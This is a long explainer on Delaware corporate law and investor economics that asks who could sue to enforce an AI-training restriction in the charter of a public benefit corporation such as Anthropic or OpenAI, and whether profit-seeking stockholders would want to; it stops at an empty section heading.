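# Who can enforce an AI company's charter when the stockholders profit from breaking it

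## Who may sue when an AI company breaks a restriction in its charter?

A corporation's charter is the founding document that its organizers file with a state government. In Delaware, where most large American public companies are incorporated, it is formally called the certificate of incorporation. The charter sets out the company's purpose and classes of stock, and it can limit what the company may do. Directors run the company within those limits. Stockholders elect the directors and vote on charter amendments, so directors cannot remove a limit on their own. A published safety policy is easier to change because the company can rewrite it itself.

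That makes the charter a natural place for a promise about dangerous technology. A charter restriction is a clause that forbids specified kinds of AI development, outright or until some condition is met. When directors ignore the restriction, someone has to sue to enforce it, and the court has to accept that this person has standing, which is the legal right to bring the suit.

Suppose an AI company's charter says the corporation has no power to train a system above a stated capability level until it has passed an outside safety review. The directors approve a training run that will take the next model past that level, although no outside reviewer has examined it. A stockholder with 100 shares learns of the plan and wants to stop it. Whether she can sue depends on Delaware law.

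A stockholder can bring a direct suit or a derivative suit. In a direct suit, she enforces a right of her own, such as the right to vote her shares. In a derivative suit, she enforces a right that belongs to the corporation, and any money recovered goes to the corporation. Directors normally decide whether a company sues, so a derivative plaintiff must first demand that the board act or show that a demand would be futile. Delaware also requires a derivative plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the wrong, so a person cannot buy shares afterwards in order to bring the case. A direct suit requires no demand on the board.

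### What the charters of Anthropic and OpenAI contain

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and OpenAI Group, the developer of ChatGPT, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose charter must name a specific public benefit, and Delaware has allowed the form since 2013. Anthropic's charter, as amended on 7 May 2026, commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026), a Reuters explainer. The first version, from 2021, ended instead with "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), who worked from copies that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state.

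Neither version specifies a capability level, test or event at which the company must stop. The only restriction is the word "responsibly", and reasonable people could disagree about whether a given training run is responsible.

No pause clause has surfaced elsewhere in the certificate. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post written just after its author received the document from Delaware, reported a single new fact of moderate importance, and a ban on training would presumably have ranked higher. But the post was mainly about Anthropic's governing trust, and Anthropic has since amended the certificate. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, is better evidence. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, concluded that Anthropic will slow development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement,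 not on its own. If Anthropic were already bound by a unilateral pause clause, it would have had to warn investors about it.

OpenAI's certificate goes further than Anthropic's purpose clause by restricting how the board decides. On safety and security issues, the directors must consider only the company's mission, to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and not the stockholders' financial interests. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI records this rule, and Delaware News (2025), the state's news service, lists it among the conditions on which Delaware's attorney general let OpenAI restructure.

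This rule governs what directors may consider. It does not forbid the company to build anything, and directors who thought only of the mission could still approve the training run in the hypothetical case, perhaps because a less careful rival would otherwise do it first. The rule's scope is also unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates that includes a former OpenAI employee, notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

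OpenAI's explicit promises to stop are all outside the certificate. The OpenAI Charter, despite its name, is a statement of principles. In it, the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that this promise would legally bind the PBC only if the certificate contained it, which it does not. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for halting development once a model reaches "critical" capabilities, but the framework is company policy. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has a safety committee with authority to halt releases, but the committee's approval right over the PBC rests on a contract. A stockholder who objects to a training run can cite all three documents as evidence, but she cannot claim that breaking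 any of them breaks the charter.

### The duty to balance

A stockholder who can rely only on a purpose clause has to sue over the balancing requirement in § 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Under that section, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter.

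*Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a practice note for lawyers (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo 2020), sets out what a complaint must allege. The plaintiff can claim that the directors have stopped pursuing one of the interests, or pursue it so weakly that they are consciously disregarding it. Or she can accept that they pursue all the interests but claim that they made a trade-off no rational person would make. Both claims are hard to prove against a working AI laboratory. Its directors can point to the safety research it pays for and argue that the company does more good at the front of the field than behind it, an argument the court only has to find rational.

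Section 365(b) adds two further obstacles. First, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Humanity is the beneficiary in Anthropic's purpose clause, but a person cannot sue the directors merely as a beneficiary. Second, a balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties to the company and its stockholders if it is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, relied on this protection to dismiss every claim in its first case on the duties of public benefit corporation directors, as Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* (2026) reports. Anthropic described the same protection to investors before its listing.

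Under § 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. A director can therefore count as "disinterested" when voting on training that would sharply raise the value of their shares.

The same subsection limits what a successful plaintiff can get. Unless a director has a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on directors' personal liability, so a company can shield its board from paying damages. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo conclude that the plaintiff would have to ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. A charter can reverse this default, since § 365(c) applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". Founders who wanted their directors to take the mission seriously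 could use that option, which would burden only the directors.

Under § 367, the plaintiffs in a balancing suit must also own at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or stock with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. Holders may combine their shares to reach it. The threshold applies to both direct and derivative suits, and derivative plaintiffs must also satisfy all the usual conditions. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo explain the rule as a way to confine suits over the public benefit to holders with an appreciable stake, which the woman with 100 shares does not have.

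### Acts beyond the company's power

Her complaint, though, is that the company had no power to start the run, because the charter fixed the level and the review had not happened. She does not need to argue that the directors weighed profit and safety badly, since on her account the charter gave them no discretion. It would make no difference if they had spent a month on the decision and sincerely believed that the run would benefit humanity.

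Section 124 of Delaware's corporation law covers acts beyond a corporation's power, which lawyers call *ultra vires* acts. A contract or transfer of property is not invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to make it, so outsiders don't have to study a company's charter before doing business with it. The lack of power can still be raised in three kinds of proceeding. A stockholder may sue the corporation to enjoin the act, according to the text in Justia's *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires* (2012). The corporation may sue its present or former directors and officers for the loss the act caused, and stockholders may bring that claim on its behalf in a representative suit, according to the text in FindLaw's *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires*, as of January 2026. The state's attorney general may also sue, without needing to own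 stock.

For the woman with 100 shares, the suit to enjoin is the useful one. The text opens it to "a stockholder" and sets no minimum holding, so on its face one share is enough. The suit is against the corporation, not the directors, so the § 365(b) protection, which concerns whether directors have met their duties, is largely irrelevant. A board that has met every duty still cannot exercise a power the company does not have. Whether a court would order a training run to stop is a separate question of remedy.

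She would struggle to prove a claim for loss if the forbidden training run produces a model that sells, because the company will have made money from the breach.

The most relevant ruling on whether breaking a charter clause counts as acting without "capacity or power" under § 124 is *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau*, a 2012 Court of Chancery case about a merger that, as Delaware Litigation frames the issue, violated the company's certificate of incorporation. According to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Clarifies Ultra Vires Statute*, the court held that § 124 does not limit suits against directors for breach of duty, but does protect a closed transaction from some attacks on the company's power to make it. A commentator at Widener Law, discussing an opinion with this same result, explains that § 124 barred the plaintiff's attempt to undo the merger because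 the plaintiff had not sued to enjoin it, while the claim that the directors had breached their duties survived. The commentator was surprised, having understood the section to cover a narrower class of claims.

The ruling, which at least one specialist did not expect, provides some authority for treating a charter violation as a § 124 matter. It supports letting someone enforce a charter restriction under a section that sets no minimum holding, but she has to act quickly. The section covers a suit to enjoin the act before it is complete. If she waits, she may be left with a claim against the directors, in which the quality of their decision matters again.

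A merger closes on a particular day, but training a model takes weeks or months and produces files that the company can use for years, so it is hard to say which moment corresponds to the closing. It could be the end of the training run, or each later use of the model could be a new unauthorized act, in which case a stockholder who missed the training could still sue over the release. The merger ruling does not settle this, but a careful drafter would settle it in advance by making the clause cover the use and release of a forbidden model as well as its training.

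Stockholders need to act quickly, but they mostly cannot see what the company is doing. Under § 366, a PBC has to report to them on its public benefit only once every two years, and CNA notes that no law requires an independent audit of whether it keeps to its mission. A training run could start and finish between two reports. The Delaware Code lets a charter require more frequent statements, publication, or certification by a third party. Without such a requirement, the holder in the hypothetical case would depend on a journalist or an employee to tell her that she had grounds to sue.

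### Does the ownership threshold reach a flat prohibition?

The woman can use § 124 only if § 367 does not bar her claim, and going by its wording, it should not. Section 367 applies to "any action to enforce the balancing requirement of § 365(a)", and a claim that the company lacked the power to act does not enforce a duty to balance. The legislature had a broader term, "public benefit provisions", which § 362 defines as the charter provisions that the PBC subchapter contemplates. It used that term in § 365(b) but not in § 367. Under § 361, a PBC also remains subject to all of Delaware's corporation law except where the PBC rules add to it or differ from it, and nothing in those rules changes who may sue under § 124.

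Reading § 367 to cover the claim would also have a strange result. If an ordinary corporation had the same restriction in its charter, a holder of one share could sue to enjoin a breach. Under that reading, the holder would lose this right as soon as the company became a PBC, a form that exists to make companies take interests other than profit seriously.

The company's lawyers could reasonably argue that a restriction on dangerous training exists to serve the public benefit, so a suit over the restriction is a suit about the public benefit. Section 367 covers direct, derivative "or any other type of action", which suggests that the legislature did not want plaintiffs to escape the threshold by relabelling their claims. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's description of the threshold's purpose also helps this argument, because it refers to suits to enforce "the public benefit purpose", a wider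 category than the statute's. They also worry about circumvention in a related case, where a parent company's stockholder sues on behalf of a PBC that the parent owns.

The narrow reading is better because the text favors it, and the argument from purpose succeeds only if the text is read more broadly than it is written. But the question appears to be undecided. The Chancery decision of July 2026 concerned the sale of a company, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a law firm's commentary written after that decision, still describes the case law on the duties of PBC directors as scarce.

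The outcome would depend largely on how the founders had written the clause. The version in the hypothetical case is about as favorable to a plaintiff as a clause can be, because it denies the corporation a power and ties the denial to a measured level and an outside review. If the clause instead told directors not to approve training that was unsafe "without adequate review", they would have to judge what was unsafe and what was adequate. They would say that they had made that judgment with care, and the dispute would start to look like a balancing case, in which the threshold and the protection for directors could both apply again. A similar problem arises if the charter sets a numerical level but lets the board decide whether a model has crossed it. Placing the clause in the statement of public benefit, rather than in its own article, would give the company's lawyers another argument.

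OpenAI's rule on safety decisions falls between the two kinds of claim. A stockholder who sued because the directors had considered profit would not be enforcing a duty to balance, since the certificate forbids balancing on these issues. She could fairly argue from the wording of § 367 that the threshold did not apply to her. But she could not point to a forbidden act, and would need to prove what the directors considered when they decided.

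### The threshold in numbers

A plaintiff who owns enough stock to meet the threshold can avoid the argument about § 367. The amount required depends almost entirely on whether the company has listed its shares.

Anthropic was private until November 2026. A funding round completed on 28 May 2026 valued it at $965 billion, according to Yellow's *Anthropic Submits Secret S-1, Eyes October IPO At Near-Trillion Valuation* (2026), and O'Brien (2026), of the Associated Press, gave the same figure when the company filed to go public. The statute counts shares in this case, not dollars, but 2% of the company was worth $19.3 billion at that valuation. Far fewer than fifty holders owned that much. Amazon and Google each held enough stock to sue alone, while an employee with a few million dollars in stock would have needed several thousand colleagues with as much to join the suit.

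OpenAI was still private in September 2026, though it was reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner. When it restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion and a 2% stake about $10 billion. The company's value has risen since.

The $2 million alternative became available to Anthropic's stockholders when its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83, reported by The Tech Portal, $2 million was about 24,100 shares. The company's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at that price, so 2% would have been about 265 million shares, worth about $22 billion. The smaller figure governs, which lowered the threshold by a factor of about 11,000. The $2 million figure is the smaller one for any listed company worth more than $100 million, because 2% of $100 million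 is $2 million.

The number of shares needed to sue depends on the price on the day of filing. Early indications on the first morning of trading ran as high as $107, a price at which about 18,700 shares would be enough. Holders can pool their stock, so a hundred people who each spent about $20,000 on 241 shares at the offer price could file together. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in the offering, enough for some 40,000 separate holdings of the required size. All the outstanding shares could in theory make up at most about 550,000 such holdings, compared with fifty before the listing.

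This greatly increases the number of possible plaintiffs and brings in people who previously couldn't buy the stock, but it does little to change what stockholders want. Most people who bought at $83 did so because they expected the price to rise, encouraged by analysts' early estimates, which ran from a fair value of $92 to a two-year target of $155. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it needs new models to earn that money back. A court order that halted training would lower the share price, and every holder would lose in proportion to their stake. The threshold for a balancing suit adds slightly to this disincentive, because the plaintiffs must together hold at least $2 million of stock, and a successful suit would probably lower its price.

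## What would each stockholder gain or lose by stopping the breach?

A court order to stop the forbidden training run would cost stockholders money, but the run itself could end in a disaster that left their shares worthless. A stockholder who cares only about money wants the order only when its expected cost is lower than that of letting the run continue, and a small model shows when this is the case.

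Let V be the company's value if it breaks the restriction and nothing goes wrong. Obeying the restriction reduces that value by a fraction d, to (1 − d)V. Breaking it adds a probability p of a disaster that wipes out the company and does harm H to everyone else.

A stockholder who owns nothing else compares (1 − d)V with (1 − p)V, the company's expected value after a breach. Ignoring legal costs, this holder wants enforcement only if p is greater than d. The size of the holding makes no difference. H doesn't either, because a stockholder can lose the whole investment but does not have to pay for damage beyond it. Society also bears H, so it gains from enforcement if p(V + H) is greater than dV, or equivalently if p is greater than dV/(V + H).

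Suppose V is $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's approximate value at the offer price according to The Tech Portal, counting options and other claims on new shares as stock. Let d be 20% and H be $30 trillion, about a year's output of the American economy. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has a good estimate of d or H. With them, the holder's threshold is 20%, while society's is $0.3 trillion divided by $31.5 trillion, or about 1%.

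When p is between those two thresholds, stockholders profit from a breach that makes the world worse off. If p is 5%, the breach raises the company's expected value by $225 billion, from $1.2 trillion to $1.425 trillion, while everyone other than the stockholders bears an expected loss of $1.5 trillion. Raising H to $300 trillion would lower society's threshold to about 0.1% but leave the stockholders' threshold at 20%.

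### Costs, rivals and the option to sell

Even a holder who thinks p is above d may not sue. The woman with 100 shares has $8,300 of stock at the offer price. If she is sure that p is 25%, stopping the run raises the company's expected value by 5% of V, or $75 billion, of which her share is $415. If the suit costs her $1 million, she would need $20 million of stock to break even, even if she were certain to win. The other holders would get nearly all the benefit and pay nothing. Lawyers who take their fee from what the suit recovers can change this calculation, at least when it recovers money.

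Rivals weaken the case for enforcement further. Suppose half of the added risk would arise anyway, because another laboratory would train a similar model. Society's threshold roughly doubles, to 1.9%, and the single-stock holder's rises to 33%. (It doesn't quite double, because if the rival causes the disaster anyway, obeying the restriction has cost the holder nothing extra.)

A rival that keeps training also takes customers, which raises d. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A restriction that blocked this plan could cost much more than 20% of V. If it cost 60%, the holder's threshold would be 60%, while society's would still be only about 3%.

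But a short halt might cost less than 20%. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had more demand than it could serve and bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Chips that stopped training a new model could serve existing customers instead, at least until a rival's better model drew those customers away.

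A holder who fears a disaster can also sell. Suppose the woman puts p at 25%, while other investors think the risk is negligible and will pay $83 a share. She gets that $83 if she sells, but if she sues and wins, each share falls to about $66. A holder who cares only about money does better by selling than by suing whenever buyers put the risk below d. If buyers put it above d, most other holders also want the restriction enforced, and the board has its own reason to obey it.

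The Tech Portal reports that most holders from before the offering agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and that co-founders and holders of more than 0.5% agreed to wait up to 365 days. Exceptions to these agreements cover about 3.6 billion shares. Until the restrictions end, a large holder who fears a disaster is less able to sell, which makes a lawsuit somewhat more attractive.

### Companies that own the stock and sell the computing power

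The largest outside holders are also Anthropic's suppliers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives their stakes from the amended prospectus of 17 November 2026. Anthropic then enlarged the offering, so the final percentages are probably a little lower. The commitments to Amazon, Google and Broadcom come from the Hindustan Times report. Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) covers the investments Microsoft and Nvidia had promised by June. The figures for Microsoft's cloud contract and rented Nvidia chips come from the first public filing, which thezvi discusses based on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

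| Company | Stock in Anthropic | What Anthropic has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7%, or 23.8% if all its notes became shares | About $110 billion of cloud services |
| Google | 13.7% | About $121 billion, plus a planned $125–150 billion of chips with no fixed commitment |
| Microsoft | $5 billion promised, plus shares bought alongside the public offering | $31 billion of cloud services |
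| Nvidia | $10 billion promised, plus shares bought alongside the public offering | Up to $86 billion to rent Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda |
| Broadcom | Shares bought alongside the public offering | About $161 billion of equipment leases |

Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N holders as mainly "strategic business partners" and gives Class N the same rights as the public's Class A shares, except on voting and conversion. So Amazon and Google cannot vote out a director, but they appear to have the same right to sue as any other stockholder, and they can afford to sue.

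Whether Amazon would want to stop the breach is less obvious than the size of its stake suggests. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* puts its holding at 1.92 billion shares, worth about $159 billion at the offer price. On the stock alone, a court order that cut V by 20% would cost Amazon about $32 billion, and its threshold would be 20%, the same as any other stockholder's. Its unconverted notes add to that exposure. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon's and Google's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, so a noteholder gains almost as much as a stockholder from each dollar added to the share price.

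The cloud contract could move Amazon's threshold either way. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 and pay any shortfall, even if it doesn't use the computing power. If Amazon earned 30 cents of profit on each dollar, the contract would bring it $33 billion. A disaster would destroy that profit along with the shares. If a halted Anthropic could still pay in full, Amazon would have more to protect, and its threshold would fall to about 17%. If the halt left Anthropic able to pay only half, the threshold would rise to about 25%.

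Anthropic could pay its commitments for a while. At the end of September 2026, it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments and about $70 billion of commitments due within twelve months. But that cash is only about a seventh of its total spending commitments. Amazon has also agreed to lend up to $15 billion in installments as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity, which ties the relationship more closely to growth.

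Amazon also has a retail and cloud business to lose. The market valued the whole company at $2.79 trillion in mid-November. If the disaster also destroyed a tenth of Amazon's value outside Anthropic, its threshold on the stock would fall to between 7% and 8%, which is still several times society's threshold. A large company with most of its assets elsewhere therefore has more reason to fear a disaster than an investor who owns only Anthropic.

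Google has a different motive, because it competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models. Its stake was worth about $149 billion at the offer price, so a 20% fall would cost it about $30 billion. If the $300 billion that Anthropic lost in total moved to rivals, Google would make up that loss by gaining a tenth of it. Google could then have a commercial reason to enforce the restriction, although losing Anthropic's future chip orders would weaken that reason. The suit would do little for safety if the customers and the training both moved to Gemini.

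The cloud companies also earn money each time a customer uses Anthropic's models through their platforms. Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that they collected about 16 cents on each dollar of these sales in 2025. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that relying on so few partners could "give rise to conflicts of interest". If a supplier did come to fear a training run, it could also put more direct pressure on Anthropic than a lawsuit would, because Anthropic depends on it for computing power.

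Microsoft is in a similar position at OpenAI. It held 27% of the company in late 2025 after backing it with $13.75 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. That stake was worth about $135 billion when OpenAI restructured at a valuation of roughly $500 billion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, says that much of Microsoft's investment reportedly came as cloud computing credits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze the company's work.

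### Venture funds and employees

Venture funds most resemble the stockholder in the model. Menlo Ventures reportedly turned about $1 billion into a stake worth more than $14 billion, and Spark Capital turned $777 million into about $7 billion. These figures come from press reports because Anthropic's prospectus names only Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, as large holders. The Harvard chapter notes that venture investors spread money over many companies in the hope of "one or two 'home runs'", so they favor risky strategies at each company.

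Fund managers' pay adds a little to this, because they commonly keep about a fifth of a fund's gains and bear none of its losses. On Menlo's figures, that arrangement would raise the manager's threshold only from 20% to about 21.5%, because the fund would still have an enormous gain after a 20% fall. Timing probably matters more, because a fund that plans to sell within a year loses nothing if the disaster comes in the third year. The p that affects its decision is therefore smaller than the true p.

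Employees with options have more reason than ordinary stockholders to oppose a halt. An option to buy a share at a fixed price of $50 is worth $33 if used when the stock trades at $83, but only about $16 if the stock falls by a fifth. If enforcement caused that fall, it would halve the option's value, so the employee would want enforcement only if p were above about 50%.

Anthropic has 1.77 billion options outstanding and about 5,300 employees. If current staff held all the options, which is unlikely, the average employee would have about 334,000 and would gain up to $334,000 from each dollar added to the share price. The Harvard chapter also says that job losses do little to restrain such employees, because skilled AI developers can easily find work elsewhere. The calculation applies less well to employees who have pledged shares to charity.

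### Investors who own a little of everything

Index funds hold every company in a chosen index. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, and funds that track that index would then have to buy its stock and hold it for as long as Anthropic stayed in the index. They could not sell in response to a dangerous training run. They would also own shares in companies that a disaster would damage, so part of H would fall on their own investors.

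An investor who owns 0.1% of every listed company, including Anthropic, would lose $1.5 billion on Anthropic in a disaster and, if half of H falls on listed companies, $15 billion on everything else. Enforcement would cost this investor $300 million, so the threshold is about 1.8%, very close to society's. On these assumptions, the largest and most ordinary kind of investor would want the restriction enforced in almost every case in which the public would.

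That calculation leaves out what the investor would lose on other AI stocks. If a court order stopped Anthropic, investors might conclude that other limits on AI could hold too, and expect slower growth across the industry. Amazon and Alphabet were together worth about $6.3 trillion in mid-November. If their value fell by 5% beyond what they lost on their Anthropic shares, this investor would lose another $314 million. Enforcement would then cost the investor about twice as much, and the threshold would be 3.7%.

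Shares in chipmakers and other cloud companies would probably fall as well. If the combined loss on all other AI companies reached $3 trillion, the diversified investor's threshold would be 20%, the same as for someone who owned only Anthropic. Gains at listed rivals that won Anthropic's customers might offset some of the loss. But the more business moved to rivals that kept training, the less the order would reduce the risk of a disaster.

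So the diversified investor's threshold is probably lower than the single-stock holder's, by an amount that depends on how dominant AI companies are in the market. But an index fund manager is still unlikely to sue. With p at 5% and the two-company loss included, enforcement is worth about $211 million to the investor in the example. A manager who charges 0.05% a year would collect only about $105,000 more in annual fees and would have to pay for the suit out of that, while competing funds would get the same benefit for free.

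A Delaware court has heard a case based on the interests of diversified investors. James McRitchie, a stockholder in Meta, sued its directors, officers and controlling stockholder, alleging that they ran the company to raise its own value at the expense of the wider economy. He relied on news reports that Meta had put user engagement ahead of safety, including the mental health of teenage girls. Institutions held 75% of Meta's public shares in June 2023, and most institutions diversify. McRitchie argued that the directors' duty to "stockholders" was therefore a duty to investors with holdings across the market.

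In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed the complaint. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company and have no duty to protect those stockholders' other investments. Directors may consider harm to society when it affects the company's long-term value, since a company that becomes a pariah will not prosper for long. He took the problem of harm outside the company seriously but thought regulation could address it better than corporate law.

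Laster also saw a danger in McRitchie's theory. He cited corporate law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that an investor with shares in competing firms may want all of them to produce less and charge more. That would raise the portfolio's value but hurt customers. Similarly, an investor with stakes in Anthropic, Google and Microsoft might welcome a halt at Anthropic because it would let the others raise prices. A court could not easily tell this motive from concern about safety.

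The ruling matters less to a suit over a flat prohibition than it might seem. McRitchie needed a broad duty because he could not point to any rule in Meta's charter. A stockholder who sues because the charter denies the company the power to train a model does not have to show that directors had a duty to protect her other investments. Laster even noted that a Delaware charter can redirect directors' duties toward diversified stockholders, which is a much larger change than restricting training.

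The decision does more damage to a suit over the balancing requirement. That rule covers stockholders' "pecuniary interests", and after *McRitchie* a court would probably read that phrase as their interests in this company alone. The plaintiff would have to argue the wider harm under the other two interests, those of affected people and the public benefit, on which directors have wide discretion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agrees that the law does not compel boards to serve diversified investors. It argues that a board may still choose to, but that the opinion's broad language could cast doubt on that freedom.

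### Stockholders who care about other people

So far, everyone in the model wants only money. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales dispute that assumption in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. As the *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* chapter explains, they argue that a company should serve its stockholders' preferences, including those about the harm it does. One reason is that preventing damage, for example by leaving coal unburned, is often cheaper than repairing it. A stockholder who profited from a dangerous AI model might be unable to undo the harm at any price.

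Even so, Hart and Zingales expect public companies to abandon their social commitments over time, which they call "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because it plans to increase profits by running the company in a harmful way. Each stockholder might prefer that the bid fail, but her own shares will hardly affect the result, so she feels little responsibility for it and takes the money. When enough stockholders do the same, the bid succeeds. Directors who foresee this adopt the harmful strategy first to keep their jobs. Many also believe that the law requires them to maximize profit.

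A stockholder with 100 shares has almost no effect on a takeover, but if she can sue to stop the training run, her decision might determine whether it goes ahead. With p at 5%, winning would cost her 15% of her holding, or $1,245, before legal fees, and would spare other people an expected $1.5 trillion of harm, so she would not need to be very altruistic to sue.

She might even accept it for selfish reasons, if the disaster could kill her. Suppose she values her own life at $10 million, roughly what American regulators use, and the run adds a 1% chance of her death. Avoiding that risk would be worth $100,000 to her, which is more than the fall in the share price would take from anyone with less than about $500,000 of stock. The model leaves this out because it includes only the effect on the holder's shares.

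Both arguments weaken as the holding grows, because a larger stockholder loses more by winning but prevents the same harm. A group with the $2 million of stock needed for a balancing suit would give up $300,000 at the same p. Amazon would give up about $24 billion on its shares alone, and its executives would be making that decision with other people's money. An ownership threshold therefore excludes the stockholders who would lose the least money by acting on conscience.

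### Amoral drift without a takeover

A hostile bidder could not take over Anthropic by buying its public shares, because the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote and the company's trust elects four of the seven directors. Hart and Zingales list unequal voting rights, protected boards and charter provisions as defenses against drift.

The Harvard chapter argues that such defenses target the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic weakened ordinary stockholders, then gave large stakes to employees and suppliers they could not do without, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". A venture fund can vote or complain, but an essential employee can leave and a cloud company can withhold computing power. The chapter argues that their stock makes these groups want profit as much as any investor does, while their importance to the company gives them far more power to insist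 on it.

The main example is OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit board dismissed Altman, and large numbers of employees threatened to leave. Microsoft offered them all jobs and was central to the negotiations that brought him back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. Employees had a lot of money at stake. A few months later, OpenAI completed a deal that let them sell shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

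These events show that employees and a supplier could defeat a board that had full legal authority. They are weaker evidence about motive. Employees may have thought that the board was wrong, or that it had handled the dismissal badly, and the chapter describes its own account of their motives as speculation. The chapter also predates Anthropic's listing, which added dispersed public stockholders like those in Hart and Zingales's original theory. Amazon, Google and the employees are still stockholders and have the same leverage as before.

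If equity causes the problem, a company could try paying people in something else. The chapter considers shares that employees receive only if the company meets safety goals over about three years. But whoever measures safety would then control everyone's pay, and a danger that appears ten years later would come too late to affect that pay. The chapter also considers bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and a low-interest debt that turns into stock if the founders abandon the mission.

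That convertible debt would give an outside investor a financial reason to prove a breach, which none of the holders above clearly has, but not necessarily a reason to stop it. Once the debt had become stock, the investor would gain from the forbidden model along with the other stockholders, and so might ask a court to declare that the company had broken its promise but let the training continue. A cash penalty would avoid this problem if the company could still pay it.

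According to the chapter, the main obstacle to both kinds of debt is a shortage of willing buyers. Private startups raise money from wealthy individuals and institutions, few of whom will accept a lower return for a social purpose. These startups cannot reach the ordinary savers Hart and Zingales have in mind, but Anthropic has been able to since November 2026.

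## Have profit-seeking stockholders enforced such limits before?

The Court of Chancery's first ruling on the duties of PBC directors came from a dispute over MPower Financing, which lends to international students who want to attend university in the United States. MPower's existing debt required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it was about to fall short.

Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and about 25% of its common stock. They offered new financing on condition that they could convert their debt into stock. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, in 2021. Conversion would raise the two firms' stake to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but MPower never held one. A committee of three directors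 with no personal interest in the deal approved the deal on 28 March 2025.

Eleven current and former stockholders, who together owned nearly 30% of the common stock, sued that August. They accused the committee of breaching its duties and the two firms of helping it do so. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) dismissed both claims before trial.

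The plaintiffs relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware case that requires directors who sell control of a company to get the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because they must weigh the price against the public benefit and the interests of the people affected. He left open whether a court should still examine whether the directors balanced those interests reasonably, which is a stricter test than the one for ordinary business decisions.

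He did not need to settle that question, because the plaintiffs could not overcome § 365(b), which protects informed and disinterested decisions. They conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they had no facts showing gross negligence. They mainly complained that the committee's financial adviser had not searched hard enough for a deal that would dilute them less. Cook observed that this concerned only the stockholders' money. The law firm Morrison Foerster noticed that the plaintiffs used the words "public benefit" only once in their complaint, to say what type of company MPower was.

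The plaintiffs argued that the committee had done no balancing, but they first made that argument in a brief, which cannot add allegations to a complaint. Cook also pointed out that they could have demanded the company's records before suing.

One plaintiff, Educational Testing Service, is the nonprofit that runs the TOEFL and GRE exams, so it had reasons besides profit to care about international students. It still joined a complaint about dilution. This is only modest evidence of what stockholders care about, because the new owners may have planned to keep lending to the same students. If so, the plaintiffs had no neglect of the mission to complain about.

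### Pleading a safety case after *Drakes Landing*

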